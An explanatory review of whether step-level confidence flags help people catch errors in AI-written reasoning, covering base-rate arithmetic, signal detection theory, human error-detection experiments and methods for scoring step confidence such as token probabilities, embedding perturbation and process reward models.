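# Does highlighting uncertain steps help people catch errors in AI reasoning?

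## What is a step-level confidence flag, and when could it help?

Many AI systems write out their reasoning step by step before they give an answer. A step-level confidence flag is a mark beside one of those steps, warning the reader that it may be wrong. Checking every line of a long solution is slow, so the flags are meant to help readers with limited time focus on the doubtful steps. But readers may stop checking the unmarked steps or, if most marked steps turn out to be correct, stop checking those too. Radiologists, pilots and hospital doctors have worked with similar marks and alerts for decades, so much of the relevant evidence is older than these AI systems.

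Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 maths solutions from language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and had human experts mark the first mistake in each, if there was one. One of the problems asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. In condensed form, the model's solution runs like this:

1. Cosine repeats every 360°.
2. 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
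3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ). Therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
5. Therefore n = 28.

Step 3 is wrong. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, but that symmetry gives cos θ = cos(360° − θ), so cos 208° = cos 152° and the right answer is n = 152. The error is easy to miss because the sentence begins with a true statement.

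An interface without flags shows those five lines and nothing more. An interface with flags shows the same five lines with one of them changed:

> 3. ⚠ *Low confidence: check this step.* Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ). Therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).

The flag only hints at where to look. It doesn't correct the step or explain what is wrong with it, and it could just as well have marked step 2, which is correct.

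### What counts as a wrong step

A reasoning step is one unit of a written AI solution, such as a calculation, an inference or a factual premise. Someone has to decide where each step ends. Zheng and colleagues found that some models started a new line after every fragment while others put several pieces of logic in one paragraph, so they had another model re-divide the solutions into logically complete steps. Raw reasoning traces, the long working that some models produce before a final answer, are harder to divide. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that they lack clean step boundaries and that their steps vary a good deal in importance. Any error rate per step therefore depends partly on how finely someone has divided the text.

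Deciding which steps are wrong takes more rules. Zheng and colleagues count a step as wrong if it contains a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a gap that affects the solution's validity. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) labelled AI solutions to hard physics questions and were more lenient about gaps. They didn't penalize a model for making a plausible but unproved claim, or for trying an approach and dropping it, but they counted a false claim as an error even if the model made it while exploring.

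Steps that come after a mistake are hard to label. Step 4 above, for example, applies correct trigonometry to a wrong number. Zheng's and Yeadon's teams avoid the problem by recording only the earliest error. In *Hard2Verify*, a set of AI solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) also mark as wrong every step that derives from an earlier mistake. The cosine solution therefore has one wrong step under the earliest-error rule and three under the *Hard2Verify* rule.

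Experts don't reliably agree on where an error is either. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step (64% when answers one step apart counted as agreement). This matters for scoring flags, because under strict scoring a flag one line away from the labeled error counts as both a miss and a false alarm, even though a reader who started checking at that line would probably have found the mistake.

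A correct final answer also doesn't mean that the steps are sound. Of the 237 physics solutions, 107 contained an error, and 24 of those 107 still reached the right answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the wrong steps in raw traces from two reasoning models, QwQ and R1, went unused, mostly because the model switched to another strategy or corrected itself a few lines later. A flag on such a step would be accurate but nearly useless, which is a reason to care more about flags on the finished solution than on the trace.

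### The score behind the flag

An interface flags steps using a confidence score, a number that should track the chance that a step is right. Systems can get this score in several ways, such as asking the model for it. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual share of correct steps, so if a thousand steps are scored at 90%, about nine hundred of them should be right. But calibration alone doesn't make a score useful for flagging. If 2% of steps are wrong and every step gets a score of 98%, the score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people find the wrong steps, because it is the same for all of them.

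"Confidence" also covers several different quantities. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) asks models at each step for the probability that the step is right and the probability that every step so far is right. In the cosine example, step 4 should get a high first number and a low second one. An interface that flagged steps by the second number would mark step 3 and every step after it. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) uses "confidence" for a score of how much a step contributes to a correct answer, which it distinguishes from the model's certainty as it writes. The most useful of these quantities for finding errors is the probability that the individual step is right.

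### Why most flags are false when errors are rare

Suppose a batch of AI solutions contains 2,000 steps, of which 40 are wrong. The base rate, which is the share of all steps that are wrong, whether flagged or not, is 2%. Suppose also that the system flags 70% of the wrong steps and 10% of the correct ones. These rates and the catch rates used later are illustrative, but the same arithmetic works for other rates.

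Flag recall is the share of wrong steps that carry a flag. Here it is 70%, so 28 of the 40 wrong steps are flagged and 12 are not. Of the 1,960 correct steps, 196 are also flagged, and these flags are false alarms. The reader therefore sees 224 flags in all. Flag precision, the share of flagged steps that are wrong, is 28 out of 224, or 12.5%.

This may look like a bad flagging system, but it is mostly a consequence of the base rate. Write p for the base rate, r for flag recall and f for the share of correct steps that get a flag. Then

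precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

When p is small, even a modest f flags so many correct steps that false flags outnumber true ones. To raise precision to 50% in this example without losing recall, the system would have to cut f from 10% to about 1.4%. Designers of car collision warnings faced the same problem. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) point out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of alarms will be real, even from a sensitive system with a low false alarm rate.

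Base rates for AI reasoning vary widely. Pandit and colleagues' annotators marked 780 of 1,860 steps wrong, or 42%, in solutions by three leading models of 2025. That is about as high as one would expect, since the problems came from recent Olympiads and the count includes every step that inherited an error. At that base rate, the same imaginary flagging system would have a precision of 83%. Long routine tasks are at the low end. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates the error rate of several models on a disk-moving puzzle by running them on a random sample of steps with known answers; the rate differed between models but barely changed as the puzzle grew. An interface designer could estimate a base rate in a similar way, using human checkers where no answer key exists. It would be worth repeating the estimate for each new model, because if a better model makes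 fewer mistakes while r and f stay the same, a larger share of the flags will be false.

### Spotting errors versus objecting more often

A reader can find more errors without being a better judge of them. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for yes-or-no judgements on uncertain evidence, distinguishes sensitivity from response bias. Sensitivity is how well someone tells wrong steps from right ones, and response bias is how readily they call a step wrong.

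*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes how people make yes-or-no judgments. Each item produces some amount of evidence in the observer's mind (here, a feeling that a step is wrong), and the observer says yes when the evidence passes a cut-off, called the criterion. Wrong steps feel more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so some correct steps feel more suspicious than some wrong ones. A reader who lowers the criterion will catch more errors but also object to more correct steps. The reader can catch more errors while objecting to fewer correct steps only if the overlap shrinks.

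The table shows two hypothetical readers of the same 2,000 steps. A hit is an objection to a wrong step, and a false alarm is an objection to a correct one.

| | Hits (40 wrong steps) | False alarms (1,960 correct steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparing reader | 20 (50%) | 45 (2.3%) |
| Suspicious reader | 34 (85%) | 328 (16.7%) |

The suspicious reader's hit rate is far higher, yet the two are equally good at telling wrong from right. The standard measure of sensitivity, d-prime, converts each rate into its position on a normal curve and subtracts the false-alarm figure from the hit figure. It comes to 2.0 for both readers. (The measure assumes that the evidence from wrong and right steps follows two normal curves of equal width, which Stanislaw and Todorov warn is often doubtful.)

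Someone who sees many flags on a page may object more often, and so find more errors without judging any better. That can still be worthwhile if missed errors do much more harm than mistaken objections. But a higher hit rate alone doesn't show whether readers are judging better or just objecting more, so anyone evaluating flags also needs to count false alarms. The same is true of the flagging system, whose recall is a hit rate. A designer who loosens the threshold for showing a flag raises both recall and the number of false flags.

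### When flags help the reader

The catch rate is the share of wrong steps that the human reader finds. With flags on the page it splits into two parts. Let r be flag recall, as before, let a be the catch rate on flagged errors, and let b be the catch rate on unflagged ones. The reader's total catch rate is

r × a + (1 − r) × b

Let d be the share of errors the same reader would catch with no flags anywhere. Flags help only if the total is greater than d.

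*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) gives the same equation for computer prompts on mammograms, but in terms of failures. The chance that the reader misses a cancer is the miss rate for cancers the machine marks times the chance that it marks a cancer, plus the miss rate for cancers it doesn't mark times the chance that it doesn't mark one. Subtracting every miss rate from 1 gives the formula above.

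In the earlier example, 28 of the 40 errors were flagged. Suppose that readers without flags catch half of the errors, so d = 50%. If flags raise the catch rate on flagged errors to 80% and leave the rest unchanged (a = 80%, b = 50%), the total is 71%. If readers then come to treat unmarked steps as safe and b falls to 20%, the total drops to 62%, which is still better than no flags. But if readers start clicking past flags after a few hundred false ones, so a falls back to 50%, and they have also lost the habit of checking unmarked steps, so b is 10%, the total is 38%, which is worse than the 50% they would catch without flags.

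The usual names for these failures correspond to movements in a and b:

- Complacency is checking too little because the reader trusts the system to raise problems itself. It lowers b.
- Alert fatigue is a falling response to alerts after exposure to many, most of them unhelpful. It lowers a.
- Overreliance is the broader term for accepting AI output that is wrong. A fall in either a or b adds to it.

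The base rate affects a through low precision. The formula has no term for false flags, but readers face 196 of them, and *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes a "cry-wolf effect", in which people who get too many false alarms start to ignore the automation's advice. The formula also leaves out the reader's own false alarms, so someone who rejected all 2,000 steps would have a perfect catch rate.

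The harm from complacency depends on recall. With r at 70% and a at 80%, readers catch 56% of errors from the flagged steps alone, so they beat the unaided 50% even if they never look at an unmarked step. With r at 40%, a at 80% and b at 20%, they catch 44%, so the flags do harm even though readers catch most of the flagged errors. Strigini and colleagues point out that no improvement in the machine can raise the reader's success rate above the rate on cases the machine gets right. If readers look at flagged steps but miss 20% of the errors in them, they catch at most 80% of all errors, even with perfect recall.

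b may not equal d, even though an unflagged error looks exactly like an error on a page with no flags. Strigini and colleagues warn that a reader whose aid has failed may not perform like a reader who never had one. Even readers who disregard the aid completely might do worse than unaided readers if the marks distract them.

A gap between a and b is also weak evidence that the flags had any effect, because the system may flag blatant errors and miss subtle ones. Suppose readers ignore every flag and catch 60% of the flagged errors and 27% of the unflagged ones, just as they would on a plain page. Their overall catch rate is 50%, the same as d. An observer who saw only a and b might wrongly conclude both that the flags work and that readers have grown complacent. A fair test of complacency checks whether b is lower than the rate at which similar readers catch those same errors without flags.

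For the same reason, average recall is a poor measure of a flagging system's usefulness. Strigini and colleagues give a made-up example in which 90% of cancers are easy to detect. Readers catch 86% of these with a prompt and 82% without. They catch 60% of the difficult cancers with a prompt and 10% without. Overall, they catch 81.1%. Making the machine ten times less likely to miss an easy case raises this to 81.3%, while the same improvement on difficult cases raises it to 82.9%. A system for flagging reasoning steps would similarly concentrate on the errors that readers would otherwise miss, even if that lowered average recall somewhat.

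## How well do people catch errors in AI reasoning without flags?

Without flags, readers in experiments have noticed anywhere from under 40% to over 90% of errors. This catch rate, called d in the formula above, depends heavily on the kind of error and on what the researchers asked readers to do.

### Missing steps are harder to notice than false ones

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 800 online workers one AI moral judgement each. Participants saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and step-by-step reasoning that ended in a verdict on whether the act was acceptable. The researchers left the reasoning sound in some cases and planted a single mistake in each of the others. For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and edited the text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence to negate its original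 claim. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. Participants were then asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and answered yes or no.

| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error | d-prime |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 1.4 |

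The d-prime column uses 15.5% as the false-alarm rate for all three error types. Readers who answered yes may not have found the planted mistake, so the true catch rates may be lower than those in the table.

Some of the omissions may not have looked like mistakes. Park and colleagues suggest that readers might take a missing premise as too obvious to state, and the physics annotators in the previous section, who let plausible gaps pass, might have agreed with those readers. But omissions are also hard to catch where they clearly matter. *From Process to Evidence*, a 2026 paper on legal AI, notes that a lawyer can look up a fabricated citation (an error of commission) but can find a missing precedent (an error of omission) only by redoing the research.

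AI checkers also miss most omissions unless someone tells them what to look for. When Park and colleagues asked a model the same general question they had asked the human participants, it caught 31% of the omissions. Given definitions of the three error types, it caught 79% and still objected to 20% of the sound reasoning. When told to look for a missing premise, it caught 90% but objected to half of the sound reasoning. The researchers didn't try these instructions on people, though that experiment would be easy to run.

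Omissions are a particular problem for step flags because a missing step can't be flagged. At best, an interface can mark the line after the gap. This could be a serious limitation, since omissions were the most common type of error Park and colleagues found in unaltered reasoning from six models.

### Agreement with the verdict

Participants who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error. Those who missed a planted mistake rated their agreement at 4.08 out of 7 on average, close to the 4.21 average for sound reasoning, while those who reported one averaged 3.30. These averages don't show whether agreeing with the verdict made people less likely to notice the mistake, since noticing it could also have lowered their agreement.

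The experiment offers better evidence on this point because the researchers chose the verdicts. Half of the judgements ended in the verdict human annotators had given for that situation, and half ended in the opposite one.

| Reasoning shown | Reported an error, annotators' verdict | Reported an error, opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
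| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

When the verdict was the opposite of the annotators', catch rates were 17 to 27 points higher, but false alarms also rose by 23 points. This looks like a change in response bias, with people objecting more readily to conclusions they dislike, whether or not the reasoning is flawed. Sensitivity (d-prime) didn't improve. For contradictions, it was 1.9 with the annotators' verdict and 1.5 with the opposite one, but only about a hundred people saw each combination, so that drop could be noise.

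Some of the 27% may not be false alarms. A wrong conclusion must rest on a wrong premise or inference, so it is reasonable for a reader to work backwards from it. This strategy fails when the answer is right but the reasoning is wrong, as in some of the physics solutions mentioned earlier. It also fails when the reader has no independent view of the answer, which is often why they asked an AI.

Seeing an AI's reasoning may make people more likely to trust its recommendation and agree with it, even if they know the reasoning leaves out something important. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people screen job candidates with AI advice. In one phase, the researchers gave participants a personality rating and told them the AI didn't have it. Participants' final decisions matched the AI's recommendation 77.3% of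 the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw a brief version and 81.7% when they saw a long one. Participants didn't have to find errors in the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people catch them.

### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied how sure the reasoning sounded. The hedged version used words like "might" and "perhaps", and the confident version used phrases like "definitely" and "it is evident that". They assigned the tone at random, so it was unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of hedged cases, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Their agreement with the verdict and stated trust in the system hardly changed.

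These percentages appear to include both sound and flawed reasoning, since they average 46% while the three error types average 58%. Part of the ten-point drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms, so it doesn't show that the catch rate fell by ten points. The effect was strongest for omissions, which readers already found hardest to notice.

### Noticing an error and finding it

A reader may sense that something is wrong without knowing where. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, measured noticing an error and locating it separately. They recruited 50 people in university classes and showed them solutions, in six formats, to short maths, factual and logic problems. Some solutions contained a planted error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Participants had to pick the wrong step, say that there was no error, or say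 that they couldn't tell.

Readers noticed 92% to 96% of the errors in every format (counting "cannot determine" as noticing), but how well they located the errors depended on the format. Among readers who picked a step in a flawed solution, 95.5% picked the right one when the solution was plain step-by-step reasoning, compared with 52.2% when it used Buffer of Thoughts, a format that applies a general template for a type of problem to the case at hand. Of all the planted errors, readers located 21 of 24 in the plain format and 12 of 27 in the template format.

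Participants' preferences were a poor guide to how well they did. Most people called Plan-and-Solve, which sets out a plan before carrying it out, the most helpful format overall. Readers objected to 19.2% of the correct solutions in that format, compared with 7.7% (two of 26) in the plain one. The rate was highest, at 20.8% (five of 24), for Least-to-Most, which splits a problem into smaller questions and which participants most often chose as the easiest format for locating errors. These false-alarm rates are uncertain because they rest on so few answers, but the difference in locating errors is much harder to attribute to chance.

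Plain text did worst, however, in an experiment by Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They gave 125 undergraduates ten solutions each to school maths problems, in one of four layouts. Students judged 73.5% of solutions correctly with plain text, 80.6% when they could step through the text one piece at a time, 82.5% with a code-like layout and 85.6% with a diagram of connected steps. All three interactive layouts also added a summary of the problem and colour-coded the quantities in it, so the experiment can't show which feature helped. (The colours only helped readers to follow a quantity from line to line. They didn't mark doubtful steps.)

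Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, better than any of the four groups. A layout that only made students more suspicious would have raised their scores. The better evidence that the interactive layouts helped is that students using them located the wrong step 79.3% to 85.2% of the time, against 66.1% with plain text. That is difficult to do through suspicion alone when a solution has four to seven steps. The paper reports an identical test statistic for accuracy, error location and response time, so at least some of those figures are probably copying mistakes.

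The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Lim and colleagues changed how the model wrote the solution, so their formats differed in length, wording and detail. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed how it was displayed. Perhaps structure helps when it makes the same reasoning easier to follow, but not when it gives people more to read.

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) reports an experiment that fits this explanation. It tested a structured format that split solutions into self-contained steps with clickable links between them, which made the solutions about three times as long. The 80 participants rated this format as more useful and easier to use than plain reasoning, but they judged 62% of solutions correctly with it, compared with 68% with plain reasoning. The difference wasn't statistically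 significant. Half of the solutions were wrong, so guessing would have scored 50%.

### Experts checking AI output

Expertise helps people catch AI errors, but even experts miss many. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

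Even the most experienced group of these radiologists gave a wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, though they could see the image and were trained to read it. The suggestion came with no argument to check, so these results don't measure how often people catch errors in reasoning steps.

Very limited evidence suggests that doctors editing AI drafts do better at catching invented details. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes that six emergency doctors had worked from. The auditors found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied, and every doctor except the least experienced removed it. The auditors also found six omissions. When the same doctors wrote notes on those cases by hand, they left out the same information 21 times out of 36, so the omissions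 may not have been important.

Omissions can matter more in replies to patients. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compares 132 AI drafts that clinicians used with 1,438 that they discarded. An automated checker found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded one, which suggests that clinicians filtered out many of the bad drafts, although they may have discarded some for other reasons. A few subtle errors were slightly more common in the used drafts, including failure to refer the patient for more urgent care, which was 1.1 percentage points more frequent. That difference amounts to only one or two of the 132 drafts, but it is what we would expect if reviewers correct errors in the text but overlook omissions. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, likewise concludes that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians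 to spot.

### Why the rates differ so much

The table compares the four experiments that asked people to check written reasoning. For Zhou's and Schröppel's experiments, it covers only the plain format. Neither paper reports the catch rate directly, so the table gives the range that fits the published figures.

| Experiment | Material | Share of items with an error | Errors noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
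| Lim and colleagues | Short maths, factual and logic problems | 43% | 92–96% |
| Zhou and colleagues | School maths, planted errors | 90% | 71–82% |
| Schröppel | School maths, the model's own errors | 50% | 36–56% |
| Park and colleagues | Moral judgements | about 75% | 39–69% |

Lim's readers had an unusual advantage because they saw six solutions to the same problem, only some of which contained errors, and could spot mistakes by comparing them. A reader with a single solution can't do this. The subject also matters, because a reader can check a sum by redoing it but can't settle a moral question that way.

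The contrast between Zhou's and Schröppel's results is more worrying, since both experiments used school maths problems from the same collection. Zhou's team used planted errors of nine kinds, such as wrong units or a wrong operator. Schröppel used a model's own mistakes, and 19 of the 43 people who saw plain reasoning never recognised either of their two wrong solutions. That model gets about 95% of these problems right, so its mistakes come from the few that are hardest for it, which may also be hard for people. The participants also differed, with students in one experiment and online workers in the other, so the type of error may not explain the whole gap. But if it explains much of the gap, d will tend to fall as models improve and stop making easy mistakes.

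Participants in all four experiments also had to say whether the reasoning contained an error. Few people read AI answers that way in ordinary use, where they usually want the answer and may skim the steps. The radiologists' task was closer to normal work because they had to rate a mammogram rather than the AI's suggestion, and their accuracy fell sharply when the suggestion was wrong. Everyday catch rates are therefore probably lower than those in the table, and may be lower still for long solutions. Lim's solutions averaged about four steps and Zhou's had at most seven, so a willing reader could check every line.

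## Do confidence scores point at the wrong steps?

Some confidence scores identify wrong steps no better than chance. Others do much better, but they still miss many errors and flag many correct steps.

Researchers usually rate a confidence score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC alone doesn't determine how many flags would fall on correct steps, because that also depends on the threshold for flagging a step and the share of steps that are wrong.

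### Word probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. A system can turn these probabilities into a score for a step in three common ways:

- The mean log probability is the average of log p over the tokens in the step.
- The minimum probability is the p of the least likely token in the step.
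- The entropy at one position is −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary. It is high when many different tokens were plausible. The system then takes the average or the maximum over the step.

Averaging token log probabilities over a step can hide a single unlikely token. If nine tokens in a ten-token step each have a probability of 0.99 and the other, a wrong digit, has 0.2, the mean log probability is −0.17, about the same as if all ten had a probability of 0.84. The lowest token probability in the step is still 0.2, which identifies the wrong digit.

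None of these scores works well on reasoning. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* compares several scores on three open models, using school maths, competition maths and questions that require chaining several facts. The AUROC for mean log probability ranged from 0.25 to 0.51, and for average entropy from 0.41 to 0.61. A figure of 0.25 means that the wrong steps usually had higher probabilities than the right ones. The figure for that model and dataset was only 0.30 when the test counted just the first error in each solution, so mistakes carried over from earlier steps don't explain the result.

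*SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) suggests a likely reason why confidence scores can point at the wrong steps. Names, dates and technical terms are hard to predict even when they are correct, so a specific, true statement can look less probable than a vague, false one.

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, ran a test that is closer to what an interface would do. They collected flawed solutions by small open models to maths problems and logic puzzles, flagged the least certain tenth of the sentences in each solution, and checked whether the flags included the first wrong sentence. Random flags would include it about 10% of the time. Mean log probability did so 10% to 20% of the time and minimum probability 15% to 27%. (A later section covers what highlights based on such probabilities did for programmers.)

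### One solution, two scores

One of Wen's puzzles is about football players who swap positions. In condensed form, a Llama model's solution includes these steps:

1. Alice is at right midfield and Claire is in goal.
2. Alice and Claire trade positions.
3. Alice is now in goal and Claire is at left midfield.
4. At the end of the match, Claire is at left midfield.

Step 3 is the first error, since Claire should have taken over at right midfield. Step 4 repeats the mistake after a swap that doesn't involve her. The table shows the probability of one word from each of these two steps, before and after the researchers slightly disturbed the model's input.

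| Word | Probability | After the disturbance | Drop in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "left" (step 3) | 0.773 | 0.696 | 0.105 |
| "At" (step 4) | 0.252 | 0.248 | 0.016 |

If these two words decide their steps' scores, minimum probability flags step 4 and the disturbance score flags step 3. "At" is improbable only because the sentence could have begun with "After" or "Now" and meant the same thing. Step 4 is also wrong, but minimum probability would probably have flagged it even if Claire's position had been right. "Left" looks fairly safe at 77%, but the main alternative, at 22%, was "right", which would have changed the meaning and been correct.

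Wen and colleagues disturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. They add a little random noise to every embedding, recompute the probability of each token the model wrote, and repeat this 20 times. A token's score is the variance of its log probability across the 20 runs, and a step's score is the highest score among its tokens. In a second version, they shift all the embeddings in the direction that most reduces the probability of the whole solution, then record how far each token's log probability falls.

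The second version worked better in most of the tests. Its top tenth of sentences included the first error in 34% to 45% of solutions, and its top fifth included it in 50% to 59%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the researchers used two stronger models. The top fifth included the first error 43% of the time for gpt-oss-20b and 50% for Qwen3.5, compared with 30% and 38% for minimum probability.

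These figures still allow many false flags. In a solution of 20 sentences, flagging the top fifth produces four flags. If they include the first error half the time, only one flag in eight lands on it, although some of the others may land on steps that inherit the mistake. The test also used only solutions that contained an error. The scores rank sentences within a solution and aren't comparable between solutions, so a system that always flagged the top fifth would flag as many sentences in an error-free solution of the same length. Wen and colleagues suggest first screening out reliable answers by checking whether the model gives the same answer when asked again.

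They also tested whether better-placed flags lead to better corrections, using GPT-5.6 in place of a human inspector. GPT-5.6 checked only the flagged tenth of each doubtful solution and sent its comments to the model that wrote the solution. On 100 precalculus problems, Llama got 43% right by majority vote. Its accuracy stayed at 43% with comments on the steps flagged by minimum probability, but rose to 51% with comments on the steps flagged by the second disturbance method. On logic puzzles, where the models already got over 90% right by voting, the choice of score made little difference.

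### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model. In one version, the model rates its confidence from 0 to 100. Another, called P(true), shows the model a step, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability the model assigns to the answer "true".

P(true) did poorly in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures*, with AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.53. Zhang and colleagues got similar results when they asked models about factual answers. One model, Qwen3-14B, judged 93.8% of claims to be true, so its judgments gave little basis for ranking them. Its ratings from 0 to 100 were only slightly more informative, with an AUROC of 0.59.

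These models were fairly small. A stronger model that reasons before it judges can do much better, as the verifier benchmarks below show. The poor results may therefore have more to do with asking a weak model for an immediate verdict than with asking a model for a verdict at all.

### Agreement between repeated solutions

A system can also have the model solve a problem many times and check which steps recur. Wording and order vary between good solutions, but they usually pass through the same intermediate results. The Stepwise Confidence Attribution method in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* builds on this idea. It samples 20 solutions, keeps those that reach the right answer, and in its simpler version computes

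confidence of a step = average, over the correct solutions, of the similarity between the step and its closest match in each one

A model that predicts whether one sentence implies another can measure similarity. A variant averages over all the steps in each solution instead of taking the closest match. The more elaborate version turns each solution into a graph of intermediate results and finds the parts it shares with correct solutions. It then trains a small neural network to predict which steps belong to those shared parts. Once trained, the network can score a new solution without an answer key.

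The graph version had the highest AUROC in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Its scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.81 and were lowest on competition maths. A simple matching method did better than the graph version, scoring 0.82 against 0.66, on GPT-4 solutions whose steps people had labelled. Those solutions were ordinary prose, without the explicit structure that the graph version relies on.

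For two of the models, the researchers also checked 50 wrong solutions each by hand. The lowest-scored step matched the human-identified error in 30 of one model's solutions and 40 of the other's.

The paper also reports that only 15% to 22% of the steps in the lowest-scored fifth were correct, which would mean that around 80% of flagged steps were wrong. This is hard to reconcile with its other results. If it were true for Llama on competition maths, about 51% of the remaining steps should have been correct after that fifth was removed. The paper reports 45%, the same as after removing a fifth of the steps by entropy, which ranked steps about as well as chance. The precision figures therefore aren't reliable enough to use in designing an interface.

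The scores aren't well calibrated either. On average, the graph version's scores differed from the actual share of correct steps by 18 to 41 percentage points. A designer could use these scores to choose which steps to flag, but shouldn't show them as probabilities.

The best method depends on the kind of error. Wen and colleagues tested two methods of detecting false claims in short celebrity biographies written by models. A score based on agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.89, compared with 0.58 to 0.68 for a score based on disturbing the embeddings. The agreement score did worse on reasoning because it also flagged the sentences that followed from the first mistake. A maths solution that relies on an imperfectly recalled theorem could need both methods.

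### Reading the model's internal state

Sampling 20 solutions for every question is expensive. A probe, a small network that reads the numbers a model computes internally as it writes, can estimate the same disagreement from a single answer. Zhang and colleagues trained one called SpanUQ on factual questions and biographies. For each claim in an answer, another model checked 20 fresh answers to see whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The probe learned to predict

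disagreement = contradicting answers / (supporting answers + contradicting answers)

SpanUQ's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.94 on five models, far above the other scores in the comparison. But this measures how well it predicts disagreement between samples, which it was trained to do, not how well it finds false claims.

The researchers therefore hired five people to check 2,000 claims against outside sources, and 18.6% were wrong. They reported how many errors remained after removing the least certain fifth of claims under each score. These figures give the recall and precision of flagging that fifth.

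| Score used to flag a fifth of the claims | Flag recall | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | 19% |
| P(true) | 28% | 26% |
| Stated confidence, 0–100 | 29% | 27% |
| Agreement with 10 other samples | 31% | 29% |
| Entropy | 35% | 32% |
| SpanUQ | 55% | 51% |

The comparison is unfair to P(true), stated confidence and agreement. Each produced one score for a whole answer, which the researchers assigned to every claim in it, so the scores couldn't separate true claims from false ones in the same answer.

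SpanUQ flags 55% of wrong claims and 12% of correct ones. If those rates held and only 2% of claims were wrong, the share of flagged claims that are wrong would fall from 51% to about 8.5%, and readers would see about eleven false flags for every true one. Reasoning may also be harder to score than facts, and Zhang and colleagues leave reasoning to future work.

Probes and embedding scores need access to a model's internals. A company can build them into its own model, but an outside developer working with a closed model has to use agreement or a verifier, which need only the text.

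### Verifiers trained on labelled steps

A process reward model is a separate model trained to judge steps, using solutions in which people or another AI have labelled each step right or wrong. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes a common design that inserts a marker after every step. The step's score is the probability that the model would write "Yes" at the marker, normalised against the alternative. A step that scores below some threshold counts as wrong.

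That paper adds an estimate of how reliable the verifier's score is. The adjusted score is μ − 0.5σ, where μ is the usual score and σ is its estimated uncertainty. A step with μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.2 falls to 0.7, so a system with a threshold of 0.75 would flag it even though its original score was above the threshold.

Other verifiers write out an analysis before they give a verdict. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that also receives its earlier verdicts and the steps that come later. The later steps help because a detour may look like a mistake until the solution returns from it. The verifier put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and in 15.7% with them. An interface can use later steps if it scores finished solutions, but not if it flags steps as the model writes them.

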